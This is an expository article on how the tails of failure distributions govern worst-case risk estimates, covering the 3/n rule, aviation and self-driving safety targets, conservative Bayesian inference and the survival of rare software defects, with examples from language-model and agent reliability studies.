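# How the tails of failure distributions determine estimates of worst-case risk

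## What is the tail of a failure distribution, and when does it decide the risk?

The tail of a probability distribution is the part far from its typical values. In the study of failure, it contains the heaviest loads, the weakest components and the rarest inputs. A well-made system copes with ordinary conditions, so its serious failures mostly come from unusual ones, which ordinary testing rarely includes. An estimate of catastrophic risk therefore depends on assumptions about the tail, or on methods designed to reach it. Structural engineers, hydrologists and software engineers developed such methods, and researchers who test language models have recently adopted several.

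### A cable and a program

A failure is an event in which a system does what it must not do. For example, a steel cable that holds up a platform must not snap. The load at which it snaps is its failure threshold, or strength. Strength varies between cables, and loads change from day to day. *Reliability analysis with random variables*, a chapter of an online text for engineers, combines the two in a performance function, strength minus load, which is negative when the structure fails. The cable's failure probability is the probability that this function is negative.

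Suppose that cables' breaking strengths average 100 kilonewtons, their daily peak loads average 50, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A typical cable is then twice as strong as it needs to be. The margin (strength minus load) averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 10² + 10²), so a cable breaks only when the margin is at least 3.5 or so standard deviations below its average. For a random cable on a random day, the probability is about 2 in 10,000. If the standard deviation of the load doubles to 20 and both averages stay the same, the probability rises to about 1.3%, some sixty times higher, even though a typical cable is still twice as strong as it needs to be.

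Some cables also have a latent defect, a flaw that causes no failure until particular conditions trigger it. A corroded inner strand, for example, holds on calm days but breaks in a storm. Computer scientists use different terms for this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. In 2014 lecture slides from HPI, a German computing institute, a fault is dormant while it is present but produces no error.

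Unlike a cable, a program does not wear or vary from copy to copy. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that a frozen deterministic program fails on the same input, in the same state, every time. The assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure or which inputs will arrive. The input distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, describes how often each kind of input or condition occurs in a stated use. The failure probability is the chance that one use, drawn from that distribution, ends in failure. For a deterministic program, it is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the program fails. Two people can run identical software and have different failure probabilities because one often enters inputs that cause failures and the other rarely does.

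In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) use a safety monitor as a small example. Its inputs are mostly small numbers and only occasionally large ones. Its fault can take effect only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of use. The failure probability therefore cannot exceed about 0.57%, however bad the code that handles those inputs is.

### Heavy and light tails

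That 0.57% is one value of a survival function, which gives the probability that a quantity exceeds a stated value (here 49). The inverse of this function gives the 1-in-n level, which one draw in n exceeds on average. A "100-year flood" is the 1-in-100 level of a river's yearly peak. According to *Water Questions & Answers*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) page, 100-year events should occur about 10,000 times in a million years.

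How fast the level rises with n depends on the kind of tail. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart use the exponential distribution as the dividing line. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number µ, the ratio of its survival function to e^(−µx) is unbounded as x grows. All other distributions, including the normal and the exponential, are light-tailed. They plot an exponential distribution with mean 1 alongside a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed one, whose survival function is 1/x² for x above 1. The levels for these two distributions are as follows.

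| Level | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

An engineer who has seen a hundred draws and wants to plan for a million would need to allow for three times the 1-in-100 level under the exponential and a hundred times that level under the Pareto. Extreme-value models extrapolate from observed extremes in this way, and their estimates depend heavily on the fitted tail.

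For cable strength, the dangerous side is the left tail, which contains the weakest cables. Nair and his co-authors handle a left tail by flipping the sign of the variable and applying the same definition. Strength cannot fall below zero, so its left tail is always light by this definition, and the risk of failure depends on how much probability lies between zero and the load. Nair and his co-authors also warn that some fields use "fat-tailed", "long-tailed" and "power-law" as synonyms for heavy-tailed, although each term has its own mathematical definition.

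### Four meanings of "worst case"

People use "worst case" for at least four quantities.

1. *The worst input that exists.* Frequencies play no part here. Ray and Thakkar set formal verification, which asks whether any failing input exists, against reliability estimation, which asks how much probability the failing inputs carry. One counterexample settles the question of existence and leaves the failure probability open.
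2. *The worst of n uses.* This is the largest load in a year, or the most harmful answer in a day. It is a random quantity, it tends to grow with n, and the 1-in-n level gives its rough size.
3. *The chance of at least one failure in n uses.* This matters when a single failure is intolerable, however many uses go well.
4. *The expected loss.* Multiply the probability of each outcome by its cost and add up.

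A system that fails less often can have a higher expected loss. A fault that costs $1 and occurs once in 100 uses costs a cent per use on average, while a fault that costs $10 million and occurs once in a million uses costs $10 per use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score the safety of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) by the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They leave that score out of their overall average because, they argue, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine in the average. If the tail is heavy enough, the expected loss is infinite, and the average of the losses observed so far can't estimate it.

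The chance of at least one failure follows from a short argument. If one use fails with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the others, all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in a million and n is a million, the expected number of failures is np = 1, but the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The two differ because some runs contain more than one failure. About 37% of runs contain none, 37% exactly one, 18% two and 8% more than two. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use these numbers in a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and treat the probability as roughly np, which gives 1. Their expected count is right, but the approximation for the probability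 works only when np is well below 1. At np = 0.01, for instance, the exact probability is 0.995%, close to the approximate 1%.

USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* puts the chance that a house on the 100-year floodplain floods at least once during a 30-year mortgage at 26%, which is 1 − 0.99^30. By the same formula, when n is large, the largest of n independent draws exceeds the 1-in-n level about 63% of the time, so a designer who builds exactly to that level will probably see it exceeded at least once in n uses.

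The chance of seeing at least one failure in a day depends on whether failures are independent, but the expected number of failures does not. Suppose that each day either all million uses failed, with probability 1 in a million, or none did. The expected number of failures would still be 1 a day, but the chance of seeing any on a given day would be 1 in a million.

### Two programs with the same failure rate

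Two programs can both fail once in 10,000 uses on average but distribute those failures differently across inputs. A noisy program has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each run, whatever the input. A fixed-fault program always fails on certain inputs, which make up 1 in 10,000 of its uses, and never fails on others. If either program runs once on each of 10,000 freshly drawn inputs, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Counting failures cannot distinguish the programs if each input is freshly drawn and run only once.

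Retrying distinguishes the two programs. Suppose a checker spots each failure and runs the program again on the same input. The noisy program fails both times with probability 1 in 100 million, while the fixed-fault program fails again every time, so its rate stays at 1 in 10,000. (Programmers call an intermittent bug a Heisenbug and a permanent one a Bohrbug, as the slides from HPI note.) Retrying also helps anyone who wants to make the noisy program fail, since 10,000 attempts on any input give a 63% chance of at least one failure. Retrying an ordinary input never makes the fixed-fault program fail, but someone who knows a bad input can make it fail on the first attempt.

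Filtering inputs helps only the fixed-fault program. Once the developers know the bad inputs, they can block them, and the program never fails again, though it refuses 1 request in 10,000. The noisy program still fails at the same rate on the requests that get through. Filtering outputs can help both programs. A filter that catches 99% of the noisy program's failures cuts its failure rate to 1 in a million. The fixed-fault program produces the same bad output each time it gets the same bad input, so a deterministic filter either always catches that output or never does.

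A test team that can do 10,000 runs might test 100 inputs 100 times each. That plan still has a 63% chance of exposing the noisy program, but only about a 1% chance of exposing the fixed-fault program, because 99 of every 100 runs on that program repeat a result the team already has. If a failure does turn up, a programmer can reproduce it on demand and trace it in the fixed-fault program, while the noisy program will almost certainly pass the rerun. A clean result proves less than it seems to for either program, and for the fixed-fault program the number of distinct inputs limits how much it proves.

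The difference is whether the randomness comes from which input arrives or from what the system does with it. Angell and colleagues make this distinction for language models, which usually pick each next word at random from a computed distribution and so can answer the same query in many ways. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a model sampled on that query produces the behaviour in question. The overall failure probability is the average of these elicitation probabilities, weighted by how often each query occurs. In the noisy program, every input has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, while in the fixed-fault program it is 1 for a few inputs and 0 for the rest.

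The distinction between a program's randomness and its input can be removed mathematically. Ray and Thakkar treat the random seed as one more input, which turns any noisy program into a deterministic one with a longer input. The distinction still matters in practice because a retry redraws the seed but keeps the query, and an input filter can inspect the query but not the seed.

Evaluators separate the two sources by running each task repeatedly. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a measure called pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Of two agents with 60% accuracy, one that succeeds on every task with probability 60% has a pass^5 of about 8%, while one that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks has a pass^5 of 60%. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by averaging (2q − 1)² over tasks, where q is the success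 rate on a task. That works for agents that fail often, but it is barely sensitive to rare noise. The noisy program would score 0.9996 and the fixed-fault program 1. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) compute the share of the variance in scores that lies between tasks rather than between repeats of one task. By this measure the noisy program scores 0 and the fixed-fault program 1, whatever the failure rate, although estimating it for failures this rare would take an enormous number of runs.

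Real systems have both kinds of randomness. Sediqin and colleagues ran five agent configurations five times on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, the results of 18% to 46% of the tasks varied between pass, partial credit and fail. Rabanser's team found low outcome consistency in all 15 models they tested, even after turning off deliberate random sampling wherever the provider allowed it. These failures occur at rates of tens of percent.

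To study rarer failures, Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it always chose the most probable next word, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 random answers per query. The exact figure deserves some caution because an automated judge scored the answers. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of the queries.

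### When the tail matters little

In many systems, failures are frequent, minor and independent, so the tail matters little to the risk. For example, a writing aid might make a bad suggestion 1 time in 20. Naive sampling, or drawing ordinary cases from the input distribution and counting failures, is good enough here. In 2,000 trials it will find about 100 failures, give or take 10, which gives the failure rate to within about a tenth of its value. If each bad suggestion wastes a minute of the user's time, a million uses will waste about 50,000 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 220, and no single failure will noticeably change the total.

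Human review often limits the harm that failures cause. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is why coding assistants are widely used despite their imperfect reliability. They also argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Zhao similarly notes that frequent harmless errors make a service unreliable without making it unsafe.

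All three conditions have to hold at once. If one bad suggestion in a million costs $10 million, nearly all of the expected loss comes from failures that 2,000 trials would almost certainly miss. And if a faulty update gives every user the same bad suggestion on the same day, the failure rate for the year may barely change, but the cost of that day grows with the number of users.

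## How much does a run of tests without failure prove?

Naive sampling works when there are failures to count. If a system passes every test, testers can calculate only an upper limit on its failure probability. Halving that limit takes twice as many tests, so showing that a system meets the strictest engineering targets would take more tests than anyone could run. To make a stronger claim, engineers need evidence from outside the tests, and the claim then depends heavily on how strong that evidence is.

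### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each use, and that testers run it n times on inputs drawn independently from its input distribution. It passes every test with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes n independent tests without failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability per test, p, is the value at which (1 − p)^n equals 5%. A system with a higher failure probability would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, so the limit is about 3/n. After 100 tests without failure, the exact limit is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

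The same formula gives the number of clean tests that a target requires.

| Target failure probability | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8.3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 11 months |
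| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | 9.5 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

Each failure raises the limit. It is about 4.7/n with one failure in n tests and about 6.3/n with two. A test plan that allows one failure therefore needs about 47,000 tests to support a target of 1 in 10,000.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that a system which passed is good also depends on how many good systems were tested. Suppose 99 of every 100 systems fail once in 10,000 uses and the other one never fails. If each is tested 30,000 times, about five of the 99 will pass by luck, so only about one in six of the systems that pass is the good one.

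### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known numerical target, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, trace it to an advisory circular of the US Federal Aviation Administration. They explain the size of the number by considering a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe across the fleet. This figure implies about 100 million flight hours, or some 3,300 a year for each aircraft. An aircraft has many such systems, so they did not think the target unreasonable.

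By the 3/n rule, showing through testing alone that a system fails at most once per billion hours on average takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is 30 times the combined working life of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 100,000 hours. Testing one copy of the system would take about 342,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take about 34 years.

Other industries have set both stricter and looser targets than this one. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in a trillion hours. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which a safety system has to act, such as an emergency shutdown). Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without failure, which is feasible. Targets in that industry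 later became stricter. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective, reports a requirement of one failure in a billion demands for the protection system of a proposed British reactor, compared with one in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

The aviation target excluded software faults. The industry's guidance on avionics software gave advice on good development practice instead of a numerical failure rate, on the grounds that no available method could confirm such a rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a target derived from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft had to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

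### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center examined ways engineers hoped to reduce the testing needed. Their example was a flight system with a failure probability of 1 in a billion per ten-hour flight, or 1 in 10 billion per hour. Observing one failure of such a system would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also a poor basis for a statistical test. In their example, keeping the risks of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one acceptable required three failures, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies.

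A reliability growth model uses debugging data to predict how often the next version of a program will fail. It fits a curve to the failure rates observed as programmers remove one bug after another, then extrapolates. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. Their flight system handles ten inputs a second, so it is allowed to fail on only about 3 inputs in a quadrillion (a million billion). On the fitted curve, the program would reach that level after programmers had removed 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, and that generously assumes the curves hold that far out. The times are so long partly because rare defects cause so few failures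 (see the next section).

Another hope was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and a voter takes the majority answer, so the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails on 1 input in a million, and they fail independently, two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion, or about once in 100 million hours at one input a second. Testers would then only have to measure the much higher failure rates of the single versions. Without independence, versions with these same failure rates could form a system whose failure probability is anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

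In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

Butler and Finelli argue that experiments could not show, at these levels, that even a better-designed set of versions fails independently. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours, which is hundreds of times more often than independence would allow. A 100-year test would most likely record no joint failures, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly means testing the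 whole system for as long as before.

They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time for their target falls to 1.3 years. The test time does not fall for a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

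Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which the failure rate has a probability distribution of its own. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what they believe before the tests, and updates it with the results. Suppose that failures arrive at an unknown constant rate λ, that the prior is flat (every rate is equally plausible), and that the system has run for T hours without failure. The updated distribution for λ is then T·e^(−λT). At a known rate λ, the system survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging that over the updated distribution gives

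P(no failure in the next t hours) = T / (T + t)

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running 1,000 more, a 9% chance of 10,000 more and a 0.1% chance of a million more. The assessor can be 95% sure of only the next 53 hours.

The flat prior gives a rate between one and two failures an hour the same weight as a rate between zero and one, which Littlewood and Strigini concede is rather unrealistic. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions, the assessor must already put that chance at 45.8% before the test, and the test raises it only to 50%.

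One possible source of such strong prior belief is the developer's record, but it supports less than one might expect. If ten products from the same process have all met their targets, and the assessor began with no view of the process, the expected chance that the next one will also succeed is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that it will not. Mathematical proof is another possible source, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence would justify somewhat stronger claims, but still far weaker ones than the strictest targets demanded.

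In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini write that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. They deny that their earlier paper fixed it at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, though people have since cited the paper that way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

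### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars raised the same problem for many more people. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American road death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as one test, they calculated 275 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same figure (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

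That calculation assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. Ladkin, who works on system safety, complained in a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the RAND report cites neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made such calculations for aircraft decades earlier. He was replying to Phil Koopman, who had called the report dated and said that the limits of such calculations had been explored a great deal since.

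If a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death, the driving alone supports a claim that its death rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate. A fleet can show much sooner that it crashes and injures people less often than human drivers do, because those events are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet does at least as well takes about 4 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash.

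Inferring the death rate from these more frequent events requires a further assumption about how many crashes are fatal. The inference is even weaker for disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements from 51 months of tests by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and estimated the median distance to the next one at roughly 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They warn against treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, because a company could reduce it without making its cars any safer.

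### Adding what the assessor already knows

Zhao and colleagues mainly object that the RAND figure leaves out everything known about a car before it reaches the road. For instance, a car might have a simple backup system that can stop it safely without machine learning. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods, and the result should count as evidence about the car's safety.

Turning that knowledge into a complete prior distribution is difficult. An assessor may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is below this value", but infinitely many distributions fit it. Choosing one for mathematical convenience adds beliefs that nobody has justified, and when the tests produce few failures or none, those beliefs can determine the result.

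Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the need to choose a single prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the idea in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the claim after the tests. The assessor can then be at least that confident, whichever of the consistent priors is right.

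In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it is below a weaker bound b. If the tests produce no failures, the most pessimistic prior has just two points. It puts probability θ at ε, the worst value that meets the goal. It puts the rest just above b, where the system breaks the claim but is as hard as possible to catch. After n clean tests, the odds that the claim is true are about

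θ/(1 − θ) × e^((b − ε)n)

Zhao and colleagues set b at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal starts at 9 to 1, so the odds have to rise by a factor of only 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who is 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure. Starting at even odds requires 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure, and starting at 95% confidence requires no road tests.

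The saving is therefore justified only if the 90% is. If an honest assessor would have started at 50% confidence in the claim, 69 million clean miles would raise it to 68%, and if at 10%, to 19%. The method stops assessors from adding unsupported detail to the prior, but it can't show whether their starting confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

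The method has other limits too. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the death rate is lower than that. A single death also greatly increases the driving required. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the requirement rises to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. After a death, the most pessimistic prior puts its 90% on a death rate of 1 per quadrillion miles, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues allow. A car that safe would hardly ever kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence against the hypothesis the assessor favoured.

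A company can also gather the evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a scheme called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small deployment to limit the risk, then uses its safe operation to justify a larger one. The company accumulates miles while providing a useful service, but the size of the risk is less certain for the first passengers than for later ones.

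### What the tests must be like

All of these calculations, classical and Bayesian, assume that the tests are independent, that their inputs follow the same distribution as in real use, that the system stays the same and that someone notices every failure.

**Independence.** Conditions such as fog can make a car fail many times in a row. If tests come in blocks of 100 that all pass or all fail together, 30,000 tests count as only 300 independent tests, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.01%. Repeated runs of a deterministic program on the same input also add no evidence, as the fixed-fault program in the previous section showed.

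Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who doubts that test results are independent. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. As tests without failure accumulate, confidence in the claim first rises and then falls, because a very long run without failure could also mean that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. A few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident in the end than none would, since they show that the tests can expose a failure and that failures don't always come in unbroken runs.

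Confidence does not fall in this way if the system might have no faults, but it can level off too low. Suppose the assessor is 70% confident that the system is fault-free and sees a 10% chance that the tests are positively correlated. By Salako and Zhao's formula, tests without failure can guarantee at most 87.5% confidence, however many are run. Reaching 95% would require another kind of evidence, such as a reason to trust the checker.

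If the tests leave out a kind of input that makes up 1% of real use, the system might fail on every such input, so no number of tests without failure can bring the upper limit on its failure rate below 1%. Each limit also holds for only one pattern of use. A later section covers inputs that change after testing.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests to be run on the version of the software that the claim covers, so strictly, every update resets n to zero. A bug fix probably lowers the failure rate in most cases, but a bad fix can raise it without limit. Zhao and colleagues note that even a growth model with an excellent record would not reflect such an increase until the next failure. Salako and Muhammad cite newer conservative methods that carry over some evidence from the old version if the assessor can justify assumptions about how the change affected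 safety.

Tests count only the failures that the checker notices. If it misses half of all failures at random, the 3/n limit doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, the tests set no limit on how often that kind occurs. Faster computers have made this problem more pressing. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that simulation allows very long test runs, after which the main doubt is whether the simulated environment and the checker are correct.

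Even a complete count of failures can omit what kind of failure each one was. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned movement. It can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a real danger, and many logs don't record which. They found that even cautious use of such logs can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Recording the kind of failure is hard because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and any error in that reconstruction carries over into the failure count.

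## Why do rare defects survive long testing?

A tester finds a defect only when an input triggers it. Each defect therefore has its own failure rate, the probability per hour of use that one of its triggering inputs arrives. Testers tend to find frequently triggered defects early, and programmers fix them. Most of the defects that remain after long testing are rarely triggered, and there may be many of them.

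If use stays the same and a defect causes r failures per hour on average, it stays hidden for t hours with probability e^(−rt). In 10,000 hours of testing, a defect that causes one failure per 100 hours is practically certain to appear, while one that causes one failure per million hours has a 99% chance of staying hidden.

Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, tested this description by running software repeatedly on independently generated inputs. The times between failures very nearly followed an exponential distribution, as the formula requires. The failure rates of individual errors varied widely, and they concluded that this variation invalidated many of the then-popular reliability models.

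### A third of the defects, under 1% of the failures

The best-known data on how widely the rates vary come from IBM. In a study published in 1984, Ed Adams examined every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used software products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures. The table below gives the averages for the nine products.

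| Average time between failures from one such defect, for one user | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the defects would each affect a given user once in 5,000 years. IBM could learn of them because many customers ran the same product, and across 5,000 installations such a defect causes about one failure a year. The proportions were similar across all nine products, with the rarest class containing between 31.2% and 34.3% of the defects in each.

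Cobb and Mills label the shares of defects as shares of failures in their table but treat them as shares of fixes in their text. The text must be right, because dividing each share by the time between failures and scaling the results to total 100% reproduces the table's last column. The data also omit defects that no customer had yet encountered, so the true share of very rare defects was probably higher.

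Suppose that a product starts with 100 defects in the average proportions and that programmers fix each one the first time it causes a failure. At the start, the product fails about once every 14 months. After 100 years of use (such as 100 machines running for a year), about 81 defects remain, but the failure rate has fallen by 88%, to about once every ten years. After 1,000 years of use, about 45 defects remain and the product fails about once every 50 years. Most of the early improvement comes from a handful of fixes, and later fixes reduce the failure rate by less and less.

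Cobb and Mills used the figures to argue that testers should draw their tests from the operational profile. The alternative, coverage testing, tries to exercise every path through a program and is as likely to find a rare defect as a frequent one. They calculated that the next fix from usage-based testing would lengthen the average time between failures 21 times as much as the next fix from coverage testing. The argument is good if all failures do about the same harm. But a method that concentrates on frequent failures is likely to leave a once-in-5,000-years defect in place, even one that could destroy the customer's records.

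Fixing rare defects can introduce new ones. Adams traced most of the failures he studied to earlier attempts to fix other failures. He concluded that once code has had hundreds of months of use, a typical user is better off installing fixes for most newly found defects only after those defects cause trouble.

### A limit that depends only on the number of defects

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) shows that an assessor can put an upper bound on a program's failure rate without knowing how often each defect causes a failure, using only the number of defects at the start, N, and the time in use, t.

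Take one defect with rate r. It is still in the program after t hours with probability e^(−rt), and if it is, it causes r failures an hour. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore

r × e^(−rt)

A frequent defect contributes little because programmers have almost certainly removed it. A rare one contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The contribution is greatest somewhere in between, where its derivative with respect to r is zero:

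e^(−rt) − rt × e^(−rt) = 0, so r = 1/t

So the most troublesome defect after t hours of testing is one that causes a failure every t hours on average. Substituting r = 1/t gives its contribution as 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. For t = 10,000 hours, the contributions are as follows.

| Failure rate of the defect | Chance that it survives 10,000 hours | Expected failures per million hours afterwards |
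|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 90% | 9 |
| 1 per million hours | 99% | 1 |

No defect can contribute more than 1/(et), whatever its rate, so N defects together contribute at most

N/(et)

For a program that starts with 100 defects and runs for 10,000 hours, the limit on the failure rate is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures per hour, which is one failure every 272 hours. Doubling the time in use halves the limit. The same program would need about 37 billion hours of use to bring the limit down to the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours.

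The limit applies to the failure rate averaged over which defects testing happens to reveal, so an individual program can exceed it. If a program has a single defect with a rate of 1/t, there is a 37% chance that the defect remains after t hours of testing. If it does, the program's failure rate is 1/t, which is 2.7 times the limit.

This method relies on an estimate of N, the number of faults, whereas a reliability growth model extrapolates. If the estimate is half the true number, the calculated limit is also half what it should be. Assessors can estimate N from the size of the program. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, agree that lines of code predict the number of faults reasonably well, but they do not think size and complexity alone can predict it accurately.

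Counting the defects that testing finds doesn't help much either. In two releases of a large commercial system that Fenton and Neil discuss, almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in use. Testers may have tested those modules thoroughly and removed their faults, while barely testing the modules with few known faults. The study had no data on testing effort that could confirm or rule this out.

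### How the spread of rates changes the result

The program's failure rate can reach N/(et) only if all N defects have the same rate r, and then only when t equals 1/r. Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what happens with other distributions of rates.

- If all the rates are equal, the failure rate after t hours is Nr × e^(−rt).
- If the rates follow an exponential distribution with average β, most defects have rates below the average and a few have rates several times higher. The failure rate is Nβ/(1 + βt)², which is never more than N/(4t).
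- If the spread is reciprocal, each tenfold range of rates contains the same number of defects. There are as many between one failure per 1,000 hours and one per 10,000 as there are between one per 10,000 and one per 100,000. With N defects spread over R such ranges, the failure rate is about N/(2.3Rt), as long as 1/t lies well inside the spread.

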